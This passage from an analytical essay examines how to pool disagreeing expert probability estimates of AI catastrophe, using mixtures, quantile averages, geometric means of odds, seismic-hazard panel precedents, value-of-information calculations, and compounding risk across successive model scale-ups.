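The general reason, given by Cooke, is that the variance of an equally weighted mixture is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means. Here that is 16.7 + 600.3 squared percentage points, so 97% of the variance comes from disagreement between the forecasters. But the spread of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. If the second forecaster's range were 4% to 24% instead of 40% to 60%, the quantile average would still be 10.5 points wide.

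Quantile averaging makes more sense when forecasters have similar models and differ mainly because of noise. A mixture of well-calibrated distributions is then generally too wide, for the same reason the average of well-calibrated probabilities is underconfident. Taylor and Meng describe the quantile average as sharper and potentially better calibrated. They also mention trimmed pools, in which an analyst leaves out some forecasts to control the spread. For AI risk, leaving out the most extreme distributions could remove the disagreement that the official needs to know about.

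Cooke tested both methods on 49 studies in which 530 experts gave distributions for 580 quantities with known answers, scoring the pooled distributions the way the seed-question method scores individual experts. Quantile averages failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 28 studies, while equally weighted mixtures failed in two. Quantile averages were roughly twice as informative, but that extra precision was unjustified in the 28 studies where they failed. This is good evidence against using quantile averaging by default, though the studies covered measurable quantities, and nobody can observe the true probability of an AI catastrophe.

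### Risks with several stages: the Fermi paradox

Using distributions instead of single numbers can also change the result when an estimate is the product of several uncertain factors. The best-known example concerns life on other planets. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why people had seen no sign of other civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars. Researchers often approach this question with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the fraction of suitable planets where life begins.

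*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from using a single figure for each factor when estimating how many civilisations exist. In its example, a galaxy has 100 billion stars, and the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors. If every factor is 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion, the expected number of civilisations is 100, and the probability of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If each factor is instead unknown and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, the expected number is still 100, but the probability of an empty galaxy rises to 21%. This happens because a few low factors can make civilisations extremely rare, while other combinations make them common enough to keep the average at 100.

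They then applied the idea to published estimates by picking one estimate of each factor at random, multiplying them, and repeating this many times. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but in 30% of cases the expected number was below one. When they replaced the published figures with their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty, the mean was 27 million, the median was 0.32, and the share below one was 52%. The result depends mainly on the origin of life, whose rate they considered uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude. Even with the most optimistic published figure for every other factor, the share below one was 41%.

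Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor separately, which assumes that a low value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the others. They checked two ways events in space could link the factors and found only modest effects. The assumption is harder to defend when the factors are people's opinions about AI.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

Carlsmith's six-step argument about power-seeking AI is also a product of uncertain factors. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 15%, offered prizes for essays that might change its mind. One entry, Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk*, applied the Fermi-paradox method to a version of Carlsmith's argument that assumed human-level AI would be invented.

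Bates surveyed 42 readers of three online communities that often discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. He asked for a single probability for each of the six stages. Some answers were missing, and Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%. He then ran 5,000 simulations. For each stage, the simulation picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers together.

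The geometric mean of the odds across the simulations was equivalent to a 1.6% risk, and the ordinary mean was 9.7%. More than half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave 50% or more. Bates concluded that "means are misleading" here, and that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

The explanation was that low and high answers don't cancel out when multiplied. Four stages at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and even a sixth stage at 100% can't raise that. Low answers do pull down the result of a typical simulation, but this effect doesn't lower the mean. When the simulations draw each stage's probability independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, apart from random variation. After a reader pointed this out, Bates confirmed that multiplying the six average answers gives 9.74%, almost exactly the mean of the 5,000 simulations.

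### Why 1.6% isn't the probability of catastrophe

Several readers objected to using 1.6% as the headline figure. It can't be the overall probability of catastrophe under the essay's own distribution. A 5% chance that the risk is at least 50% contributes at least 0.05 × 50%, or 2.5%, before counting any other possibility.

A simpler case shows the same thing. Suppose you win a game if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. If you play many times, with a newly chosen second coin each time, you will win about 25% of the games. Taking the geometric mean of the odds of winning in the two cases gives a probability of only 9%.

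The comparison with the Fermi paradox also fails here. The paradox concerns the probability that billions of stars all failed to produce a civilisation, and uncertainty about the factors raises that probability enormously. An AI catastrophe is more like a civilisation arising at one particular star. In the example with nine factors, the probability of that is one in a billion whether the factors are treated as known or uncertain.

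In reply, Bates said that either mean was defensible but that the whole distribution mattered more than any single figure. Bates compared the situation to buying a house in an area with a 10% average risk of fire each year, then learning that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% risk and all others 1%. About 18% of the houses would then have the bad wiring. A buyer would do better to find out who wired the house than to prepare for a 10% risk.

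That is a good reason to care about distributions, but it doesn't support Bates's claim about which world we live in. A homeowner can check who wired the house. Respondents had no way to enter a distribution in the survey, so the spread in the simulations comes only from differences between their single figures. If all 42 had given identical answers, the simulations would have shown no uncertainty, even if every respondent had been guessing.

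### Multiplying before or after pooling

The other major objection was that the simulations treat each person's answers as unrelated. Suppose one person gives 40% for each of six stages and another gives 90%. Multiplying each person's answers gives overall estimates of 0.4% and 53.1%, which average 26.8%. If the computer draws each stage separately, only two of the 64 combinations take all six answers from the same person. The other 62 mix low and high answers, which neither person did. The mean falls to 0.65⁶, or 7.5%.

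The order matters in real data too. Nine of the outside reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave a single figure for all six steps. Their answers produce these results:

| | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each person's figures, then pool | 11.2% | 1.3% |
| Pool each step, then multiply | 5.6% | 4.6% |

Pooling first halves the estimate when using the average, because reviewers who gave high figures for one step tended to give high figures for others. It more than triples the estimate when using the geometric mean of odds. The 1.3% would be 5.2% without the reviewer who put the overall risk at 0.00002%.

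Whether to multiply or pool first depends on why people disagree. If each person has a consistent outlook and one of them may be right, the analyst should multiply each person's figures first, to keep each outlook intact. Pooling first is better if the stages call for different expertise and an optimist about one stage is no more likely than anyone else to be an optimist about the next. The analyst could then use engineers' figures for whether safe systems are hard to build and security experts' figures for whether people could stop a dangerous one.

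Bates accepted that this was the most serious objection, but reported that the respondents' answers were only weakly related, mostly through the question of how hard it is to align AI with human aims, and that merging related stages barely changed the geometric mean. However, when Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers, the ordinary mean rose from 9.7% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. Missing answers explain a little of the difference. Bates considered an error of this size tolerable when estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten, but it was decisive for the contest because 17.3% is higher than the 15% that the essay was trying to lower.

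The 1.6% was also sensitive to extreme answers. When Bates reran the simulations without the highest and lowest tenth of answers at each stage, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

### Does splitting a risk into stages make it look smaller?

Keeping each person's answers together doesn't help if the choice of stages biases the answers. Many people avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, and multiplication turns this caution into a strong conclusion. Someone who gives each of six steps an 80% chance gets a 26% risk of catastrophe if catastrophe requires all six, but a 74% risk if survival requires all six.

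Soares made this objection to Carlsmith's report, and other reviewers had similar doubts. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland argues that Carlsmith's steps focus on avoiding a catastrophe, when people should be asking how the world could reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. Lifland thinks this leads readers to underestimate the risk. One reviewer gave six probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%.

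Reversing the stages would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* reports a discussion of a computer model based on Carlsmith's stages. The participants thought the stages were biased towards optimism, but recommended balancing them against the pessimistic version rather than replacing them with it. A practical check is to ask people for a direct overall estimate as well, and to investigate whenever it differs greatly from the product of their probabilities for the stages.

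### The superforecasters' stage-by-stage estimates

A review that Open Philanthropy funded provides such a check. Superforecasters first assessed Carlsmith's argument individually, then discussed it as a team and updated their forecasts in May 2023. Their median answers appear here beside Carlsmith's original figures:

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
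| People have strong incentives to deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six steps | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Direct overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that dangerous systems would be built, but they were far more confident that people would prevent or contain the damage. Their probabilities for the first three steps multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. For the last three steps, theirs multiply to 0.5% and Carlsmith's to 25%. From the overall figures alone, the superforecasters would simply seem less worried about AI.

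The last step is partly a question about values. People can agree that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity and still disagree about whether this would be a catastrophe, for instance because some think the systems might use that power well. Carlsmith gave this as a further reason not to defer to the superforecasters' figure of 40%. Replacing it with his 95% would raise the product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

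The respondents' direct estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their median estimates for each step. The two figures can differ because the median at each step can come from a different person, and because those who worry most about one step may also worry most about the others. Some respondents may also have distrusted the product, since the survey included a question about whether splitting the risk into steps had biased their answers.

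When asked a differently worded question, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that it would escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is higher still and more than ten times the product of the six steps. The later deadline probably accounts for some of that gap, but their answers don't show how much.

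## Choosing one number for a decision

The superforecasters' answers imply a risk of 0.2%, 1% or 2.4%, depending on the question and the calculation. An official deciding whether to adopt a safety rule has to choose one of these figures, or at least find out whether the choice would change the decision. In decision theory, the recommended figure for a single event is the mean of the official's own distribution, but the theory doesn't cover how to get that distribution from a panel that disagrees.

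### Why only the mean matters for a single event

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, works through the problem using nuclear power plant failures. Howard's main idea is the "definitive number", the number you would adopt as your probability if you knew it. For the researcher who thought AI would be either easy to control (a 1% risk) or hard to control (a 99% risk), the definitive number is either 1% or 99%.

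Suppose an option has a utility, meaning a measure of how good the result is, of *u*₁ if the event happens and *u*₀ if it doesn't. If the definitive number is *q*, the option's expected utility is *q* × *u*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *u*₀. Averaging this over the possible values of *q*, whose mean is *m*, gives

*m* × *u*₁ + (1 − *m*) × *u*₀.

Only the mean matters for the decision, so someone who is sure the risk is 10% should make the same choice as someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 0% or 20%. Howard notes that people sometimes suggest using the median instead, but says this is logically inconsistent.

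The result assumes that expected utility changes linearly with the probability. This isn't true when people run the same unknown risk repeatedly, because the chance of several occurrences depends on more than the mean probability. The result also assumes that the official must decide without learning anything more.

Some theorists reject the assumption that people should maximise expected utility. *Decision making with unreliable probabilities* (1983) presents a theory in which decisions also depend on how reliable each probability estimate is. One such rule is to judge each option by its worst expected result under any estimate reliable enough to take seriously. An official who followed it would pay for protection whenever a single credible forecaster gave a high enough risk, so the most worried forecaster would have even more influence than under averaging.

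### A sure 10 or a chance of 500

In an online debate about pooling, one participant used a choice between two options to argue that decisions require the average of the experts' probabilities. The first option is certain to be worth 10. The second is worth 500 with some probability and nothing otherwise, so it is better if that probability is above 2%. One expert puts the probability at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%.

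| | Pooled probability | Expected value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.05% | 25.25 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.04% | 5.2 |

The gamble is the better choice under the average but not under the geometric mean. It is worth 50 if the first expert is right and 0.5 if the second is. Someone who thinks each is equally likely to be right should value it at 25.25, which is the value the average gives.

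The argument gets stronger if the second expert gives a more extreme figure. If that figure is one in a billion, the average is still 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 0.001%. Using the geometric mean, even a gamble with a prize of 500,000 would be worth only 5.3, less than the sure 10. If the second expert said zero, no prize would be large enough to justify the gamble. This seems wrong when there may be an even chance that the other expert's 10% is correct. Experts do sometimes calculate a probability of one in a trillion from a model and report it without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong.

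Another participant replied that the best estimate of a probability shouldn't depend on what someone plans to do with it. If the experts have already considered each other's arguments and differ because of noise, the geometric mean may be the better estimate, in which case 1% is the right figure for the gamble too.

Howard's result doesn't settle this dispute. It implies that the official should use the mean of their own distribution after hearing the experts, which may differ from the mean of the experts' numbers. The two means are equal if the official thinks exactly one expert is right and has no idea which. An official who decides, after hearing both experts, that the probability is about 1% should decline the gamble, which is consistent with Howard's result.

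### The influence of the highest estimate

Averaging can let one person decide the outcome. If the official plans to adopt a rule whenever the average of ten estimates reaches 5%, any panel member who wants the rule can get it by saying 50%. A sceptic has no such power, since lowering an estimate from 1% to zero reduces the average by only 0.1 percentage points.

The participant who proposed the gamble also imagined two surveyors estimating the chance that a holiday rental will collapse tonight. One says 50% and the other says one in ten trillion. The participant thought you shouldn't stay there, because the average is 25%. A critic objected that both figures are absurd for a building that people are renting out. Even unsound buildings usually stand for years, so a sensible person would ignore the surveyors and use the general rate of collapse. The geometric mean of the surveyors' odds is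 about one in three million, which is at least believable.

One can accept the critic's point without giving up averaging. Buildings almost never collapse on a given night, which is a reason to distrust the first surveyor's 50% and give it very little weight. If there is a one in a million chance that this surveyor is right, the weighted average is about one in two million. The official then has to defend a judgement about the surveyor, whereas the geometric mean would lower the result even if the surveyor had just found a crack through the main beam.

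Changing the weights can't fix every case, though. Suppose a dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, one card each, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, because a player holding it would have said 0%. The third player must have it and is certain to win, but any weighted average of their two estimates is still 50%.

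### Earthquake risk at nuclear plants

Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. To judge whether nuclear plants in the eastern United States were safe, they needed each site's seismic hazard, the yearly probability that an earthquake would shake the site harder than a given level. Large earthquakes are rare in that region and scientists don't fully understand their causes, so the estimates relied heavily on expert judgement.

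Two large studies appeared in 1989. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 plant sites for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the power industry, covered most of the same sites. *Imperfect science* (Hanks, 1997) reports that the studies' median estimates generally agreed, but their means differed by a factor of 100 or more at some sites.

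The two methods gave similar results when analysts used the same inputs, so the mathematics didn't explain the discrepancy. But the teams had collected their inputs differently. For ground motion, meaning how strongly an earthquake of a given size shakes the ground at a given distance, Livermore asked experts to weight the available models and deliberately kept discussion among the experts to a minimum. At the Electric Power Research Institute, a small group of analysts chose three models and weighted them.

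One Livermore participant, known as expert 5, had an especially large effect. The Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992) tried to reconcile the two studies for the department's own sites. In an appendix, the Department of Energy compares the 85th percentile of each study's distribution with its median, for shaking at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. Assuming lognormal distributions, these ratios also imply how far each mean exceeds its median:

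| | 85th percentile ÷ median | Implied mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| Electric Power Research Institute | 3.34 | 2.0 |
| Livermore without expert 5 | 7.18 | 6.1 |
| Livermore with expert 5 | 11.17 | 15 |

Even if the two studies had the same median, Livermore's mean would be more than seven times the other study's. Including expert 5 makes Livermore's mean about 2.5 times as high.

The Department of Energy started from the median, which it considered the most stable estimate, and adjusted it using the spread between the 15th and 85th percentiles. It called the result a pseudo-mean. The argument continued after this adjustment because expert 5 also affected the 85th percentile. When a later draft included this expert's results, a reviewer complained to the department that they raised the pseudo-mean peak acceleration by about 25% to 40%.

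### Weighting an outlying expert

The sponsors of the two studies and the Department of Energy then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee to recommend a better method. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concludes that the main differences between such studies came from their procedures, not from technical questions about earthquakes.

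They warn that equal weights can let one indefensibly high estimate "swamp out the impact of all the other experts" and produce a result that nobody, including the outlying expert, considers representative of the field. They recommend equal weights only if the experts are equally credible, depend on each other's evidence to the same degree and together represent the wider scientific community.

Budnitz and colleagues define an outlier as an expert who gives an unusual estimate and can't support it with data or reasoning that the rest of the panel finds solid. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Mercalli scale, which measures shaking by its effects, could occur throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view a weight of 1/5. But if only one in a hundred experts holds it, Budnitz and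 colleagues suggest a weight of 1/100, because the panel is meant to represent the whole expert community.

This gives the official a reason to change a weight other than disliking the answer. But it measures only how common a view is, and a lone dissenter can be right. Budnitz and colleagues want a lone dissenter to have every opportunity to defend the view to the panel and outside reviewers. They also want panels to agree beforehand on the grounds for removing a member.

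Very high estimates of AI risk are too common to treat this way. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the 95th percentile answer was 70%, so roughly one respondent in twenty gave that figure or more. A weight of 1/100 for everyone who says 50% would misrepresent the field. It would also be hard to show that these people have no reasonable argument, since the sceptics in the 2023 experiment spent weeks studying their case and understood it well.

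Discussion among experts may do more than reweighting their estimates. Budnitz and colleagues recommend that experts explain their models to each other, see how their answers affect the final result, and then revise those answers. Each expert first gives a personal estimate, then estimates what the whole community would conclude with the same information. Livermore went back to its experts in the early 1990s, and the Department of Energy reports that the laboratory's revised means were significantly lower.

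### Mean or median?

The dispute over which summary engineers should design for continued after the committee's work. In 2005 the seismic hazard specialists Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued against relying on the mean, because a few unlikely but extreme assumptions can dominate it. They preferred a percentile chosen to match the desired level of confidence. The Livermore figures illustrate their concern, since the mean with expert 5 included is higher than about 88% of the distribution under the lognormal assumption.

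Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro replied the same year in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*. All three had worked on the committee's report, Cornell as a committee member. Their defense of the mean was much like Howard's. They argued that it takes all the uncertainty into account and is needed to calculate expected losses.

McGuire and colleagues' argument is stronger when the official trusts the distribution. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk of a catastrophe is 50%, and a 90% chance that it is zero. The median and the 85th percentile are both zero, so an official who used either would spend nothing on prevention, although the overall risk is 5%. Abrahamson and Bommer's concern is more persuasive when the top of the distribution is little more than a guess. A percentile can then be a useful check on the mean, but choosing which percentile to use is also a judgement,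 and in the Livermore study the 85th percentile was 11 times the median.

### What to report

Because any single figure leaves out information, Budnitz and colleagues recommend reporting the mean together with the 5th, 15th, 50th, 85th and 95th percentiles. When a study uses several experts, they also want each expert's results and tests of how the answer changes when an important assumption changes. An analyst can do much the same for AI risk.

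Suppose five forecasters put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 50%. The $10 billion safety rule discussed earlier, which would prevent a $100 trillion loss, is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.01%. If the rule instead cost $5 trillion, it would be worth adopting only if the risk were above 5%.

| Summary | Risk | $10 billion rule | $5 trillion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.9% | adopt | adopt |
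| Median | 1% | adopt | reject |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | adopt | reject |
| Mean without the highest estimate | 1.15% | adopt | reject |
| Mean without the lowest estimate | 13.6% | adopt | adopt |

The official can adopt the cheaper rule without deciding how to pool the estimates, because even the most sceptical forecaster's 0.1% is ten times the threshold. Budnitz and colleagues similarly advise against arguing over an expert's weight when it barely affects the final answer. They add that the weight given to an exceptionally low estimate usually makes little difference.

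The expensive rule is different because the decision depends on one person. The analyst should then work out how much weight that person needs for the rule to be worthwhile. If *w* is the weight on 50% and the other four share the rest equally, the mean reaches the threshold when

*w* × 50% + (1 − *w*) × 1.15% = 5%,

which gives a weight of 7.9%. The official no longer has to choose between pooling formulas in the abstract. If the official thinks one of the five is right, the question is whether the most worried forecaster has more than about a one in thirteen chance of being that person. Equal weighting implies a chance of one in five. A weight of 1/100 would lower the mean to 1.6%, and the official would reject the rule.

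An analyst should report this break-even weight along with the reasons for the highest estimate. An official who sees only "mean 10.9%, median 1%" might take the lower figure as a compromise, without realising that this amounts to ignoring one of the five forecasters.

### What better information would be worth

The official may also be able to pay for research before deciding. The spread of the estimates affects how much the official could gain from that research, even though it doesn't affect an immediate decision about a single event.

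With equal weights, adopting the expensive rule costs $5 trillion, while rejecting it has an expected loss of $10.9 trillion. The official should adopt it if no more information is available. Now suppose a study could show which of the five forecasters is right. There is a one in five chance that it would confirm the 50%, and the official would adopt the rule. Otherwise the official would reject the rule and face an average expected loss of $1.15 trillion. The expected cost with the study is

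0.2 × $5 trillion + 0.8 × $1.15 trillion = $1.92 trillion.

The study is therefore worth up to $3.08 trillion, the difference between this and the $5 trillion the official would otherwise spend. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen without the rule would be worth more, about $4.45 trillion, because the official would then pay for the rule only when it was needed. Howard shows that such foresight is always worth at least as much as knowing the definitive number.

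The same study is worth nothing for the $10 billion rule, because the official would adopt the rule whichever forecaster was right. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* argues that this is common. Official guidance often urges analysts to describe how uncertain their probabilities are, but the description often has no value to the decision-maker.

Real research is also fallible. Suppose the study only tests whether the most worried forecaster is right, and is equally reliable whether the answer is yes or no. For the expensive rule, its value falls quickly as it becomes less reliable:

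| Chance that the study is correct | Value of the study |
|---|---|
| 100% | $3.08 trillion |
| 90% | $1.87 trillion |
| 80% | $0.66 trillion |
| 70% | 0 |

A study that is correct 70% of the time is worth nothing here. Even a reassuring result would leave a 9.7% chance that the worried forecaster is right, which is above the break-even weight of 7.9%, so the official would adopt the rule anyway.

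Pooling estimates too early can hide the value of further research. If three estimates of a risk are 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%, pooling them by the geometric mean of odds gives about 0.1%. An official might decide that this is too small to investigate, although one of the three estimates is a hundred times higher.

A decisive study may not exist for AI catastrophe. The organisers of the 2023 experiment found no question likely to settle much of the disagreement by 2030. Research also takes time, and the catastrophe could happen before it is finished. If the official can repeal the rule later, adopting it while the research continues avoids the danger of waiting, but someone has to bear the rule's cost in the meantime.

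## Compounding the risk over several scale-ups

Howard showed that for a single event, only the mean of the official's distribution matters. But AI companies train larger models one after another, and a risk that is tolerable once may not be tolerable six times. The total risk over a series of scale-ups depends both on the mean hazard and on whether the hazard stays the same from one step to the next.

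### The compounding formula

As with yearly hazards, if the hazard is *h* at every scale-up, the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, so the cumulative risk is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

Setting this to one half and solving for *n* gives the number of steps at which catastrophe becomes more likely than not:

*n* = ln 2 / −ln(1 − *h*).

For small hazards this is roughly 0.69/*h*. The last column of the table rounds it up to a whole step:

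| Hazard per step | Risk over five steps | Risk over six steps | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 6% | 69 |
| 7% | 30% | 35% | 10 |
| 9.1% | 38% | 44% | 8 |
| 12.5% | 49% | 55% | 6 |
| 25.5% | 77% | 83% | 3 |
| 50% | 97% | 98% | 1 |

Economists often treat a hazard as a rate instead, because rates can be added. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard that lasts a year. The cumulative hazard *H* is 12 × 0.01, or 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), or about 11%.

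The same sum shows how much risk a strict-sounding limit can allow. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk that each leading company may run, for example at 1% a month. Its worked example has three leading companies and an 18-month period of very rapid progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses this example as a scenario, not an estimate. If all three companies stayed exactly at the cap throughout, *H* would be 3 × 18 × 0.01 = 0.54, and the risk would be 42%. If the cap lengthened the period to 30 months, the risk would be 59%. Without any limits, the risk in the example is 75%.

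Gan also separates two kinds of hazard. State hazard comes from having a dangerous system in the world and builds up over time. Step hazard builds up with progress, because it comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. Tallinn's estimate is of step hazard. Taken literally, it implies that six scale-ups carry the same total risk whether they take three years or thirty. Going slower would help only if people used the time to make each step safer.

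### Checking Tallinn's arithmetic

Tallinn concluded that five or six more scale-ups at 7% each would make catastrophe more likely than not. At 7% per scale-up, the cumulative risk is 30% after five and 35% after six, and it doesn't pass 50% until the tenth. Even adding the six risks together, which slightly overstates the total, gives only 42%.

For the conclusion to hold, the hazard per step would have to be at least 1 − 0.5^(1/5), or 12.9%, with five steps, and 1 − 0.5^(1/6), or 10.9%, with six. Both figures are well inside Tallinn's range of 1% to 50% and close to 12.5%, the mean of that range if probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Compounding 12.5% gives 49% after five steps and 55% after six.

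Tallinn was speaking off the cuff, and told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that "you can calculate from there". Perhaps he based his conclusion on the whole range, and the 7% was a poor summary of it. That would make the conclusion more defensible, but only if compounding the mean is the right way to use the range, which it often isn't.

### A hazard that is fixed but unknown

Suppose AI is either easy or hard to control, and nobody knows which. Every scale-up carries a 1% risk if it is easy and a 50% risk if it is hard. If both cases are equally likely, the mean risk per scale-up is 25.5%.

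The chance of getting through six scale-ups is 0.99⁶, or 94.1%, in the easy case and 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, in the hard case. By the law of total probability, the overall chance is the average of the two, 47.9%, and the cumulative risk is 52.1%. Compounding the mean hazard instead gives 1 − 0.745⁶, or 82.9%.

The second calculation goes wrong after the first step. It applies a 25.5% hazard to the sixth scale-up, although the world rarely survives that long if AI is hard to control. Most of the risk from the hard case therefore falls in the early scale-ups.

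In general, when the hazard is fixed but unknown, one should calculate the chance of getting through all the steps for each possible hazard, and then average those chances. Compounding the mean hazard always gives a higher risk, or at best the same one. The reason is the shape of the curve (1 − *h*)ⁿ. For two or more steps it is convex, which means that it never falls below any straight line that touches it. At the mean hazard *m*, the touching line gives

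(1 − *h*)ⁿ ≥ (1 − *m*)ⁿ − *n*(1 − *m*)ⁿ⁻¹(*h* − *m*)

for every possible hazard *h*. Now average both sides over the distribution. The difference *h* − *m* averages zero, so the last term disappears, and the average chance of getting through is at least (1 − *m*)ⁿ. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The two sides are equal only if there is a single step or no uncertainty about the hazard.

Over two steps, compounding the mean hazard overstates the risk by exactly the variance of the hazard. In the easy-or-hard example, the variance is 0.245², or 0.06, so compounding the mean gives a risk of 44.5% when the correct figure is 38.5%.

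The same mistake is common in forecasts of nuclear war. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, an online essay, criticises people who take an expert's probability of war in the next year and compound it over a century. At 5% a year, that leaves a 0.6% chance of avoiding war for 100 years. If 5% is instead the average of an uncertain rate, the essay's model gives a 17% chance. With more realistic inputs, the risk of war over the century is 76% if the rate is treated as known and 57% if it is treated as uncertain.

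A simple formula comes close to the essay's 17%. In 1998 Sozou studied how much a delayed reward is worth when something may destroy it first. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of an animal that stores food which others may steal. If the animal doesn't know the rate of theft, it should weight each possible rate by the probability that it is correct. Sozou showed that if the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean *k*, which makes lower rates more likely than higher ones, the chance that the food is still there after time *t* is 1/(1 + *kt*). *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) restates the result for AI systems that learn from rewards. With *k* at 5% a year and *t* at 100 years, the formula gives 1/6, or about 17%.

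Compounding the mean also pushes the risk towards 100% if the series is long enough, even for someone who thinks there may be no danger. A commenter on the nuclear essay pointed out that the cumulative risk can't exceed the probability that the world is vulnerable. Someone who gives a 30% chance that scale-ups are harmless can't consistently put the total risk above 70%, however many scale-ups there are.

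### A fresh hazard at each step

Compounding the mean is correct if the risk at each step is independent of the risk at the others. Suppose two companies compete to train each new model, a careful one that runs a 1% risk and a reckless one that runs a 50% risk, and each is equally likely to finish first every time. The risk at each step is then a new draw from the same distribution.

The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. The chance of getting through *n* steps is therefore (1 − *m*)ⁿ, where *m* is again the mean, and the risk over six steps is 82.9%. We now learn nothing about the sixth step from getting through the first five, because a separate coin toss will decide it.

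Someone who says "1% to 50% per scale-up" could mean either case, or a mixture. If the hazard is redrawn once, after three steps, the easy-or-hard example gives a risk of 70%. If it is redrawn after every two steps, the risk is 77%. The cumulative risk is lower when each draw lasts longer, even though the mean hazard stays at 25.5%.

### Six results from one range

The table applies these methods to Tallinn's range. For the even spread on a logarithmic scale with a fixed hazard, averaging (1 − *h*)ⁿ over a range from *a* to *b* gives a cumulative risk of

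[1 / ln(*b*/*a*)] × the sum, for *j* from 1 to *n*, of [(1 − *a*)ʲ − (1 − *b*)ʲ] / *j*.

| How to use "1% to 50%" | One step | Six steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 7.1% | 36% | 52% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.1% | 44% | 62% |
| Even on a logarithmic scale, fixed hazard | 12.5% | 43% | 55% |
| Even on a logarithmic scale, fresh draws | 12.5% | 55% | 74% |
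| Half the weight on each end, fixed hazard | 25.5% | 52% | 55% |
| Half the weight on each end, fresh draws | 25.5% | 83% | 95% |

After six steps, the risk ranges from 36% to 83%, and catastrophe is more likely than not in only three of the six rows. After five steps, the even spread with fresh draws is also below one half, at 49%.

If the hazard is the same at every step, the choice of distribution matters less as the series gets longer. Putting half the weight on each end of the range gives twice the mean hazard of the even spread, but after ten steps both give a 55% risk. With half the weight on each end, most of the risk comes in the first two or three steps. If no catastrophe has happened by then, nearly all the remaining probability is on the 1% hazard, which adds little further risk. The even spread includes many middling hazards, such as 5% or 10%, so its risk accumulates more slowly.

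When the hazard per step is fixed but unknown, no single value gives the right total risk for every number of steps. For the even spread, the equivalent constant hazard is 12.5% over one step, 9.1% over six and 7.6% over ten. The geometric mean of odds happens to be close to the right value for six steps, but it is too low for one and too high for ten.

Which rows best describe Tallinn's view depends on why his range is so wide. He told Labenz that he expected AI systems to develop goals that training can't select for directly, and that the alignment methods of the time offered no clear way around this. Whether he is right about that won't change, or at least not for several generations of models, so much of the uncertainty should be fixed across scale-ups. Other causes of danger could change with each scale-up, such as which company is ahead or whether a new training method has a hidden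 flaw.

An analyst can combine both kinds of uncertainty by averaging over whatever changes at each step, compounding the result, and then averaging over whatever stays the same. Suppose a permanent fact determines whether the hazard comes from the lower or upper half of the even spread (below or above 7.1%), and each step draws a fresh hazard from that half. The average hazards in the two halves are 3.1% and 21.9%. Compounded over six steps, these give 17.2% and 77.4%, which average 47.3%. This is between the 43% for a fully fixed hazard and the 55% for fresh draws from the whole spread.

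All these figures assume that the number of steps is known and that scale-ups don't become systematically safer or more dangerous.

### Pool first or compound first?

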